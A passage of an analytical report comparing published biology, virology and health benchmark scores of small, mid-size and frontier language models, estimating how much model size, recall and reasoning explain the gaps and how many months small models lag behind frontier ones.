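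Some knowledge is not in any document, so search cannot find it. The biorisk questions that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific include some that a person could answer only by contacting the researchers involved or by having tried the procedure. GPT-5.5 still scored 78.3% on the set, counting its most common answer to each question over 32 attempts. The questions are multiple choice, so some of that score may come from ruling out unlikely options, but the model probably also worked out some answers from related knowledge.

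GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain on TroubleshootingBench suggests that specialist training can improve troubleshooting, because the test uses unpublished procedures that the model could not have memorised. OpenAI tried this training only on a frontier model, so it is unknown whether a small model could gain as much from it.

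## Published biology scores of small, mid-size and frontier models

Biology scores can show the effect of model size only when the sizes are public and the models answer the same questions under the same conditions. Ho and Berg describe benchmarks as the only biological risk evaluations that are easy to compare across companies and over time, but even benchmark results seldom meet all three requirements.

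Size seems to make a modest difference among open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters. Small models trail mid-size ones by more, but the evidence comes from tests of health and general knowledge. The main comparisons of virology troubleshooting include no score for any model known to be small, so they can't show how far small models trail.

Each pair of models differs in size by a different factor, which makes raw gaps hard to compare. Dividing the gap by the number of tenfold steps between the two sizes puts them on one scale:

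points per tenfold increase = gap in score ÷ log₁₀(larger size ÷ smaller size)

If a model 100 times larger scores 10 points higher, the gain is 5 points per tenfold increase in size, because a 100-fold difference is two tenfold increases. When two models differ in size by less than a factor of ten, the gain per tenfold increase is an extrapolation, which magnifies any error in the difference between their scores.

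### Two sizes of the same model

The gpt-oss models should be an ideal pair, since OpenAI released them together, published both sizes and filtered hazardous biology from the training data of both. But OpenAI states that it ran its biology evaluations on gpt-oss-120b, and its written findings on them do not mention gpt-oss-20b. They mostly describe how the tested models compared with human experts:

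| Test | Human score | Tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 unpublished SecureBio questions | 40% (average) | all higher |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | all lower than both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | all between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | all lower |

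OpenAI's o3, a closed frontier model at the time, scored highest on all four tests. The comparison also included three large open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. No open-weight model consistently beat the others, which is weak evidence against a strong effect of size, because Kimi K2 comes from a family of models with about a trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

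The evidence is weak because the test conditions favoured gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had trained some of the tested versions further to simulate a worst case. On a fifth test, which asked for long written answers, OpenAI let its own models browse the web but tested other companies' models without browsing.

These virology results should not be combined with SecureBio's VCT scores. People averaged 40% on OpenAI's questions, while experts scored 22.1% on VCT, so the two tests evidently differ in their questions or marking.

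Frontier models have improved on TroubleshootingBench since August 2025, when every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 44.1% in OpenAI's 2026 results. On the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%, which is still below the median expert's score.

OpenAI did publish scores for both gpt-oss models on tests of general facts, science and health. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. HealthBench consists of realistic conversations about health. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of these, and HealthBench Consensus is a subset that several physicians validated. At the highest reasoning setting on the science and health tests, the scores were:

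| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 6.7% | 16.8% | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| PersonQA | 15.5% | 29.8% | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3% | 90.0% | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 80.1% | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| HealthBench | 42.5% | 57.6% | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10.8% | 30.0% | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 82.6% | 89.9% | 7.3 | 9.8 |

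The gain on SimpleQA is close to the 15.9 points per tenfold increase that Li found for obscure facts. OpenAI expected this result because smaller models have less world knowledge. The smaller model answered 91.4% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly and left fewer than 2% unanswered, so declining to answer doesn't explain its low score.

The gap is widest on HealthBench Hard. Giving health advice is arguably closer to laboratory troubleshooting than answering quiz questions is, so this result gives some reason to expect a sizeable gap in virology too. But a poor reply can also come from weak judgement or unclear writing rather than a lack of knowledge. The smaller model's shorter training may also explain part of its lower scores on all of these tests.

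The small model gpt-oss-20b scored slightly higher on HealthBench than o1 (41.8%), an older frontier model that OpenAI describes as significantly larger. It also beat o1 on HealthBench Hard, by 10.8% to 7.9%. However, it scored about 9 points below o1 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the conversations that physicians had checked most carefully, and had the lowest score there of the seven models that OpenAI compared.

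Google's original MedGemma models, another pair from one family, differ by 21 points on MedQA, which works out to 25 points per tenfold increase in size. Both are small enough to fit on a home computer, so size can make a large difference even among small models.

### Thirteen open-weight models under the same conditions

Reflection AI compared its own model, Beam, with 12 other large open-weight models on four of SecureBio's tests of virology and related biology. Beam has 501.3 billion total parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection AI ran each model on every test three times without tools, at the model's highest reasoning setting and with a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. It counted refusals as errors.

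The table covers six models whose approximate size is known. Inkling's size comes from its name. Where Reflection AI's text doesn't give a model's exact score, the table shows the range implied by the rankings it describes.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | VCT-V2, text-only part | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | below 52% | 48.3–60% | 43.2–52.3% | up to 43.4% |
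| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | below 52% | 48.3–60% | 47.7% | up to 43.4% |
| Beam | 501 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 37.9% |
| Inkling 1T | about 1,000 | 55.5% | 48.3–60% | 51.8% | up to 43.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1,100 | 50.5% | 48.3–60% | 43.2–52.3% | up to 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 52.0% | 48.3–60% | 43.2–52.3% | 38.2% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference score on HPCT. The smallest of them is probably gpt-oss-120b, a mid-size model from August 2025, though Meta's Muse Glimmer may be smaller.

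These scores allow several rough estimates of the effect of size:

| Models | Test | Difference in size | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, Inkling, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | VCT-V2, text-only part | 3.2 times | −0.3 |
| Beam, DeepSeek V4 Pro | WCB | 3.2 times | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Beam, Inkling | MBCT | 3.5 times | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | MBCT | 5.6 times | −6.0 to 6.1 |
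| gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Pro | MBCT | 13.7 times | at most 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Pro | HPCT | 13.7 times | at most 10.3 |

The estimates that cover three or four models come from a line fitted to the models' scores, and the others come from the gap between two models. All the estimates are lower than the 15.9 points that Li found for obscure facts, and two are close to zero. On VCT-V2, DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam despite having more than three times as many parameters.

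But the models in the first three rows are too close in size to show much about its effect. If size mattered as much on VCT-V2 as it did for Li's obscure facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro should have beaten Beam by about 8 points, a gap that a 107-question test could easily miss. The three models with exact MBCT scores may also be unrepresentative, because they are only the ones Reflection AI mentioned in its text.

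gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ much more in size, with DeepSeek V4 Pro having almost 14 times as many parameters. On HPCT, no model scored below 48.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was not among the five models that scored 60% or more, so it can have led gpt-oss-120b by at most 11.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also newer, and OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss-120b's training data. Both differences should widen the gap, so the effect of size alone may be smaller than the table's upper limit.

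This limit depends on the choice of larger model. Beam could have led gpt-oss-120b by as much as 12.7 points on HPCT with only 4.3 times as many parameters, which would be 20 points per tenfold increase in parameters. With only 100 questions, the measured gap between two models could also be off by about 10 points in either direction, assuming that mostly the same questions are hard for both.

The two DeepSeek V4 models are the only pair in the table from one developer. The larger one scored higher on VCT-V2, by an unknown amount, but their MBCT scores differed by less than 5 points in one direction or the other. If DeepSeek trained both in much the same way, a 5.6-fold increase in size made little difference to performance on routine laboratory biology.

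### Differences between models from one developer

DeepSeek's later V4.1 Flash scored 60% on HPCT, which tests pathogen troubleshooting. This was higher than V4 Pro's score, though V4.1 Flash remained behind V4 Pro on VCT-V2. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4 Flash, it has 284 billion parameters, which is less than a fifth as many as V4 Pro but still far too many for a home computer.

Newer models did not always score higher. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 led the 13 models on VCT-V2 with 56.4%, while its successor GLM-5.3 scored below 52%. Kimi K3 scored at least 7 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on MBCT, but both scored 50.5% on VCT-V2. This may be because K3's training added more ordinary laboratory biology than specialist virology. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because VCT-V2 has few questions.

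Models with similar average scores can also differ on the hardest questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult ones. If a large model's advantage is also mostly on difficult tasks, an average over all questions will understate the effect of size on rare knowledge.

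If model size matters more for rare knowledge, the effect should be clearest on WCB. Kimi K3 scored highest on it with 47.9%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 43.4%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, which does not suggest such an effect, but two models are too few to rule it out.

The three models that marked the WCB answers, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the models tested. A model might favour answers that resemble its own, although one biased vote out of three could not decide a result by itself.

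### Refusals may also depend on size

Smaller models might lose more marks on biology tests by refusing questions, even if they know as much as larger models, which would distort comparisons between sizes. In early work on Beam, Reflection AI gave the same safety training to a model with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion, and the larger model refused harmless requests about half as often.

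Refusals may have lowered gpt-oss-120b's scores on the knowledge tests. On BioTIER, a SecureBio test of how models respond to harmful and harmless biology requests, it refused 61.3% of the high-risk requests, while ten of the other models refused at most 35.9%. But Beam refused slightly more high-risk requests than gpt-oss-120b and still came first on HPCT. A model that refuses many BioTIER requests may not refuse questions on the knowledge tests, which are less openly hazardous.

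WCB is the only one of the four tests with separate refusal counts. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate on it, at 4.9%, so for nearly all the models, refusals can have had little effect on WCB scores.

### The latest frontier scores

For closed frontier models, the most detailed recent figures come from SecureBio's April 2026 tests of the pre-release GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off its external biological content filter for the tests. SecureBio used a very high reasoning setting and averaged at least ten runs per test. The last column shows the best open-weight score that Reflection AI reported on the same test:

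| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Questions refused | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions, including images | 52.0% | none | not comparable |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| MBCT | 56.2% | none | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The comparison is most direct for MBCT because Reflection AI used a version from August 2025 that was already available when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max both scored about 3 points higher than GPT-5.5. The leading open-weight models have therefore roughly caught up with GPT-5.5 in routine molecular biology.

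On WCB, GPT-5.5 was still about 5 points ahead of Kimi K3 and 15 ahead of Beam. This pattern is consistent with rare knowledge being harder to match than ordinary laboratory knowledge, but it is only suggestive because different graders could produce a gap of a few points. Reflection AI used a July 2026 version of HPCT, so some of the questions may differ from those GPT-5.5 answered in April.

None of these differences can show an effect of parameter count, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.5's size. The leading open-weight models are also too large for their scores to be evidence about small models.

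Three earlier OpenAI models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB after correction for refusals: GPT-5.2 (56.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%). Each refused about 16% of the questions. Counting refusals as errors lowers their scores to roughly 47%, 48% and 53%, so their lead over GPT-5.5 depends on how refusals are counted.

Newer models may have raised these scores since April. SecureBio has, for example, also carried out a pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

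### Closed models with cheaper versions

A closed frontier model and its cheaper "mini" or "fast" version also come from the same company, but their parameter counts are not published, so the score gap between them cannot be converted into points per tenfold increase in parameters.

OpenAI compared o4-mini with o3 on several of the tests that it used for the gpt-oss models:

| Test | o4-mini | o3 | Gap in points |
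|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93.0% | 93.4% | 0.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 91.8% | 92.8% | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 17.7% | 24.9% | 7.2 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 59.8% | 9.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 17.5% | 31.6% | 14.1 |

The cheaper model nearly matched the full one on college-level exams but fell well behind on difficult health conversations and expert questions. An evaluation that used only MMLU would have missed most of the difference. Both models score close to the maximum on MMLU, which probably hides some of the gap there.

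In SecureBio's results, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.2 on WCB, a test of advanced biology, after correction for refusals. The reported uncertainty on the Pro score was 3.8 points. Some of the lead may come from using more computing power on each answer, which can raise a score without adding parameters.

Refusals are a particular problem when comparing closed models over time. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines results from several tests into a single score. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score lower on this index than older models from the same family because their providers have added safeguards.

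### Small models on WMDP-Bio

Scores for small models are easier to find on WMDP-Bio, whose questions are public. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, 72.4%, compared with about 87% on WMDP for OpenAI's o1. If all the marks beyond those expected from guessing reflect knowledge, Llama knew about 63% of the answers and o1 about 83%:

share of answers known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

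The true gap could be wider, because Llama may have answered some questions correctly by comparing the answer options. The points gained per tenfold increase in model size cannot be calculated because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style multiple-choice tests leave out troubleshooting, a major part of successful laboratory work. A small model's WMDP-Bio score is therefore a poor substitute for a VCT score.

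### What is missing for small models

Very few virology troubleshooting scores have been published for small models. OpenAI describes its gpt-oss evaluations as tests of the larger model. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with other leading models, and Reflection AI's comparison includes no model smaller than about 117 billion parameters, except possibly Muse Glimmer. None of these three sources gives an exact virology score for a model known to have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

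One reason scores for smaller models are missing is that developers run these tests to check whether a new model creates a serious risk. If gpt-oss-120b stays below OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, OpenAI has little reason to expect gpt-oss-20b to exceed it. Testing only the larger model makes sense when deciding whether to release both, but measuring the effect of size requires scores for both.

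Another obstacle is that WCB and MBCT are not public, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, so an independent researcher can't simply download the questions and test a small model.

SecureBio's public dashboard is the most promising source of comparable scores. SecureBio states that the dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures, with the same procedure for every model. This removes many of the differences between developers' own evaluations. However, SecureBio says the dashboard is meant to track frontier models, and frontier scores alone would not show when small models reached the same level.

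The most useful missing comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on SecureBio's tests. Both models are text-only, so they could answer only the 107 VCT-V2 questions without images. If size affected scores as strongly as it does on Li's obscure facts, the larger model should lead by about 12 points, just enough to distinguish from chance with 107 questions. If the effect were 7.6 points per tenfold increase in size, the rough estimate for MBCT, the gap would be less than 6 points, and detecting it would require about 300 questions. VCT-V2's text-only part, HPCT and MBCT together have 407 questions in the same format, so running both models on all three could detect this smaller effect.

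## How much of the gap is recall and how much is reasoning

Small models may trail on biology tests because they lack stored facts or because they reason less well. A gap in recall should persist, since better training has barely improved small models' recall of rare facts, while a gap in reasoning should soon close, as it has in competition mathematics. On general tests, the best small models now rival last year's frontier models on hard science questions but remain far behind on obscure facts. The main virology comparisons don't show how much each cause contributes in virology, because a troubleshooting question usually takes some recall and some reasoning.

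### One troubleshooting question, step by step

Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a routine lab method that makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The copies show up as a band on a gel. Suppose a student uses PCR to check a carton of milk for any bacteria. The student also runs a blank, a tube with every ingredient except the milk. The blank should show no band, but it shows one the same length as the bands from the milk. What went wrong?

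| Step towards the answer | What the step takes |
|---|---|
| A band means that the tube contained DNA that PCR could copy | common fact |
| The blank contained no milk, so its DNA came from somewhere else | inference |
| Something that went into every tube is the likely source | inference |
| The short pieces of DNA that start the copying can also copy each other, which leaves a short band | textbook fact |
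| This band is as long as the others, so that explanation doesn't fit | inference |
| Replacing the shared ingredients one at a time should reveal the source | inference |
| If fresh ingredients don't help, the copying enzyme may be the source, because manufacturers often grow it in bacteria and traces of their DNA can remain | less common fact |

Most of these steps are inferences, and two of the three facts are in textbooks, so a small model should manage most of the steps. The last step is harder to classify as recall or reasoning. A model may remember that these enzymes can carry bacterial DNA, or it may infer this from knowing how manufacturers make them. A specialist virology question can have the same structure but depend on facts that only a few papers report.

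A model needs both the facts and the reasoning, so its score is roughly a product:

score = share of questions for which it has the facts × share of those it reasons through correctly

In a hypothetical example, a small model has the facts for 50% of the questions and reasons correctly on 90% of those, so it scores 45%. A larger model, with 80% and 95%, scores 76%. Giving the small model the larger one's reasoning would raise its score only to 47.5%, while giving it the larger one's facts would raise it to 72%. Most of this gap therefore comes from recall, but nobody could tell that from the two scores alone. To find the cause, researchers have to change either the facts or the reasoning and keep the other fixed.

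### More thinking at the same size

Users can often set how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. More reasoning adds no facts to the model's parameters, so if it raises a score, the model must already have had useful information that it didn't use when it answered more quickly.

OpenAI tested both gpt-oss models at several thinking settings, without tools:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, high | gpt-oss-120b, low | gpt-oss-120b, high |
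|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 37.1% | 91.7% | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench | 40.4% | 42.5% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 30.0% |

On AIME, more thinking raised the small model's score by 54.6 points and cut the gap between the two sizes from 13.3 points to 0.8. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the small model's score by 14.7 points, so reasoning clearly helps on those questions. But the larger model gained nearly as much, so the gap only shrank from 10.3 points to 8.6. On HealthBench Hard, the gap grew from 13.8 points to 19.2.

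A person with a home computer could make up for a small model's size on some of these tests by letting it think for longer. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b easily beats gpt-oss-120b at its lowest on AIME, leads it by 4.4 points on GPQA Diamond and nearly ties it on MMLU, but remains more than 10 points behind on HealthBench.

None of these tests measures bare recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions to answer from memory. Some came from SimpleQA, where most questions ask for a single fact. Others came from FRAMES, where a model has to combine several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died. For six of the models, the researchers compared scores with little or no thinking and with thinking switched on:

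| Model | SimpleQA, without | SimpleQA, with | FRAMES, without | FRAMES, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |

The two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, are the only ones in the table whose size is public. Thinking doubled their scores on FRAMES but did not improve their scores on SimpleQA, apparently because they had stored few of the facts. Thinking doubled GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, so it must have stored many facts that it failed to produce when it answered without thinking.

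GPT-5 attempted 45% of SimpleQA questions when run without thinking and 56% with thinking, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 45% to 74%. Guessing more often therefore does not explain its gain. The reason for its gain on FRAMES is less clear, because when run without thinking, GPT-5 declined three-quarters of those questions.

Thinking can improve recall as well as inference, so a score that rises with thinking doesn't prove that a test measures only reasoning. Comparing a small model with a frontier model only when both answer without thinking first could also understate the gap in stored facts.

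Once models were thinking, having them think longer seldom helped. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. For gpt-oss-20b, a similar increase raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points, and about 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, but mainly because the lowest settings cut their reasoning short.

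Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Thinking only processes what a model already holds, so it can't add information about a fact that the model never stored. Suppose every possible answer is equally likely and nothing else the model knows helps to narrow them down. Then, however long it thinks:

chance of a correct answer ≤ (bits the model holds about the answer + 1) ÷ log₂(number of possible answers)

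If a museum could have opened in any of 512 years and a model has 2 bits of information about which one, it can be right at most (2 + 1) ÷ 9, or 33%, of the time. The bound is loose, since it allows a model with no information to be right 11% of the time, when such a model would be right about once in 512 attempts. The bound also doesn't apply to facts that a model can infer, so more thinking could still help with many troubleshooting questions.

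Reasoning helps more when a model can look things up. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test built around hard-to-find information, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's score from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as much reasoning.

The closest evidence for biology troubleshooting is from TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power to answer, beat GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points, or about nine questions. OpenAI does not disclose whether the two models have the same parameters. If they do, extra thinking seems to improve troubleshooting, as does the specialist training that helped GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

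### Different sizes on tests of skill and fact

If small models mainly lack facts, the gap between two sizes of the same model should be wide on tests of fact and narrow on tests of skill. The gpt-oss models partly fit this pattern. At the highest reasoning effort, the small model's score is 99% of the large model's on AIME and 89% on GPQA Diamond, but only 40% on SimpleQA.

Small models also trail large ones on some tests that don't mainly measure recall of rare facts. OpenAI reports a gap of 10.2 points on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, and 13.0 points on Tau-Bench Retail, where a model has to use a shop's software correctly to help customers. Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters leads the 12-billion version by 11.7 points on the 2026 AIME math problems but by only 5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size evidently helps with some kinds of reasoning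 too, so a wide gap on a virology test would not by itself show that the small model lacked the facts.

A better comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only how common the necessary knowledge is. OpenAI's results on MMMLU, a version of MMLU that professional translators put into 14 languages, come close to this. The subject matter and the reasoning stay the same, but a model has to know the language. At the highest thinking setting, the scores include:

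| Language | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.2% | 85.9% | 4.7 |
| German | 78.7% | 83.0% | 4.3 |
| Hindi | 78.8% | 82.2% | 3.4 |
| Swahili | 60.7% | 72.3% | 11.6 |
| Yoruba | 50.1% | 62.4% | 12.3 |

In the other nine languages, the gap is between 3.8 and 6.4 points. OpenAI does not publish how much text it used in each language, but Swahili and Yoruba are probably among the rarest in the set. Smith and colleagues note that models are trained on orders of magnitude less text in such languages. The larger model's extra advantage in Swahili and Yoruba supports the view that size matters most for rare knowledge. But some of that extra advantage arises because lower scores leave more room for a gap, and knowing a language involves more than storing separate facts.

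The scholarly references that Smith and colleagues collected are closer to pure recall, since a model can't deduce the title of a paper. Their checking system fully verified 30% of the references from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% from a version with 70 billion and 72% from the base version with 405 billion. A tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds of success by about 8 when they counted only exact titles, and by 4.4 on their usual measure, which gives partial credit. Strict scoring may magnify a difference in recall on select-all virology tests in the same way.

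Newer small models can reason much better than older ones while recalling hardly any more rare facts. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3%, about the same as the 83.3% that OpenAI reports for o3. On Li's questions about obscure facts, the two Gemma models differed by only half a point. The older model answered the GPQA questions without thinking, which probably accounts for much of the newer one's lead on that test.

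A second test of facts agrees. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, science, law and business. Each has a short, exact answer, and models answer without tools. The researchers found that accuracy rose clearly with parameter count among open-weight models. Their main score also takes account of errors:

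index = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched versions of GPT-5 in overall intelligence, measured by a composite of several tests. But they scored −42 and −45 on the knowledge index, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at its low and medium settings. Declining a question neither raises nor lowers a model's score on this index, so a cautious model can score higher than one that knows more.

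Part of that difference could be caution, but the index also limits how accurate a model can be. A model whose incorrect answers exceed its correct ones by 42 points got at most 29% of the questions right, because the two can't add up to more than 100%. For Gemma 4 31B, the maximum is 27.5%. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 39% correctly at its high setting, so both small models scored at least 10 points lower than a frontier model that they roughly matched in general ability.

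The smallest models do worse still. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Qwen3.5 4B an accuracy of 12.8% and an index of −57, meaning it answered about 70% of the questions incorrectly. Frontier models have meanwhile moved further ahead, and the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results is now 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not disclose that model's size, so the improvement might come from more parameters, better data or both.

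### Why the health scores are ambiguous

In the table of thinking settings, the gpt-oss models differ most on the health tests, and more thinking does not close those gaps. Missing medical facts are only one possible cause, because a model can recall the right treatment and still lose marks for leaving out a warning or failing to ask about symptoms.

Other scores from OpenAI suggest that factual knowledge is only part of the explanation. The o4-mini model answered more factual questions correctly than gpt-oss-120b, both on SimpleQA (23.4% against 16.8%) and on PersonQA (35.6% against 29.8%). But it scored lower on HealthBench Hard (17.5% against 30.0%), so that benchmark probably doesn't mainly measure stored facts.

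GPT-4o, an older frontier model, is an even clearer case. It scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, below the 10.8% of gpt-oss-20b, but beat that model by 6 points on the conversations that several physicians had validated. Since GPT-4o did well on those conversations, a complete lack of medical knowledge can't explain its zero. It must have lacked something else that the hard subset tests, such as thoroughness or judgement.

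SimpleQA and PersonQA contain little medicine, so gpt-oss-120b could know more medical facts than o4-mini despite knowing fewer facts in general. The health scores are useful evidence that small models give worse answers to difficult practical questions, but weak evidence about why. Any biology test that requires long written answers would have the same problem.

### Comparing biology tests by how rare their knowledge is

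Comparing results across biology tests could also help separate recall from reasoning. If recall explains most of the gap, small models should fall further behind as the tests require rarer knowledge, from WMDP-Bio to VCT to WCB. The main comparisons on VCT and WCB include no model known to be small, so they can't test this prediction.

Even with scores for small models, simply comparing gaps could mislead, because both models may do so badly on very rare facts that their scores differ little. Smith and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern for references. It predicts that a model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with 8 billion by 0.32 on their quality scale for a topic with a million published works, but by only 0.13 for a topic with 100. Li's results show a similar pattern. The gap between Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at 67 points in the fifth of seven tiers and fell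 to 14 in the hardest.

A narrower gap on WCB than on VCT would therefore not rule out a shortage of facts. The ratio of the two models' scores is more informative when both do badly. In the example with references, the larger model scores 2.3 times as high as the smaller model on the common topic and 3.5 times as high on the rare topic.

The two gpt-oss models could provide a more direct test, because each can run with different amounts of thinking and with or without documents. If more thinking let gpt-oss-20b match gpt-oss-120b on VCT-V2's text-only questions, as it nearly does on AIME, reasoning would explain most of the gap. If the gap closed only when both models received the relevant papers, missing facts would be the better explanation. A pair of models trained without OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology would be better for this test.

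## How many months or years small models trail

On general tests, the best models that run on a home computer match the scores frontier models reached about 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in virology troubleshooting is uncertain because the main comparisons include no model known to be small. The closest evidence comes from health questions and obscure facts, where the lag ranges from about 4 months to well over a year.

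### Turning points into months

To find a small model's lag, look up when a frontier model first reached the small model's score:

lag = small model's release date − date when the frontier first reached that score

This requires a dated record of frontier scores on the same test. If the record has only a few models, dividing the gap by the frontier's speed gives an estimate:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ frontier's gain in points per month

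On VCT, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025 and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026. The frontier gained 8.2 points in 12 months, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, a small model 5 points behind the frontier is about 7 months behind.

The estimated lag is much less certain than it looks. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, but this covers only random variation between runs. With 322 questions, the 8.2-point gain could be off by about 5.5 points in either direction, so the 5-point gap could represent a lag of anywhere from 4 to 22 months.

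Drawing a straight line between two models also hides when the frontier moved. If a small model scored 47% in April 2026, the line might put it 7 months behind. The true lag would be 11 months if a closed model first passed 47% in May 2025, but one month if that didn't happen until March 2026.

The same gap in points can also mean very different lags on different tests. Human experts scored 44% on a set of open-ended biology troubleshooting questions from UK AISI, a government institute that tests frontier models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by about October 2025 the best scores were almost 90% higher than theirs, or roughly 84%. Scores therefore rose about 2.5 points a month, so a 5-point gap on these questions would be a lag of only two months.

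The lag stays constant only if small models improve as fast as the frontier does. Otherwise it changes every month:

monthly change in lag = 1 − (small models' gain per month ÷ frontier's gain per month)

If small models gained 0.35 points a month on VCT, half the frontier's speed, their lag would grow by six months every year.

### Where the method fails

The calculation fails when the frontier stops rising. On WCB, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 53% in December 2025 if refusals count as errors, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% four months later. Dividing a gap by such a slow rate of gain would give a lag of many years. A small model that scored 53% in April 2026 would be four months behind if the lag were measured from the first date the frontier reached that score, but level with the frontier if it were measured from the last date the frontier was no better.

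Saturation causes a similar problem. In the tables Epoch AI published with its estimate for gaming cards, the best MMLU-Pro score rose only from 84% to 87% between December 2024 and August 2025. A one-point error in a small model's score would therefore change its estimated lag by almost three months.

Frontier models have reached the top expert percentile on VCT. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and o3 outscored 95%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the first model to outscore all of them. A small model that also outscored every expert would have the same percentile as later frontier models, even if its actual score were much lower.

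Leaving out cases where only a minimum lag is known underestimates the average lag. If small models matched three frontier models after 6, 8 and 10 months but have not matched a fourth after 18, the average for the first three is 8 months, while the average for all four will be more than 10.5 months. If nobody has tested small models on the questions, even the minimum lag is unknown.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

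Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months dates from August 2025 and describes the best small model available at each time. The scores in its tables make it possible to work out the lag for individual models, some of which trailed by more than a year:

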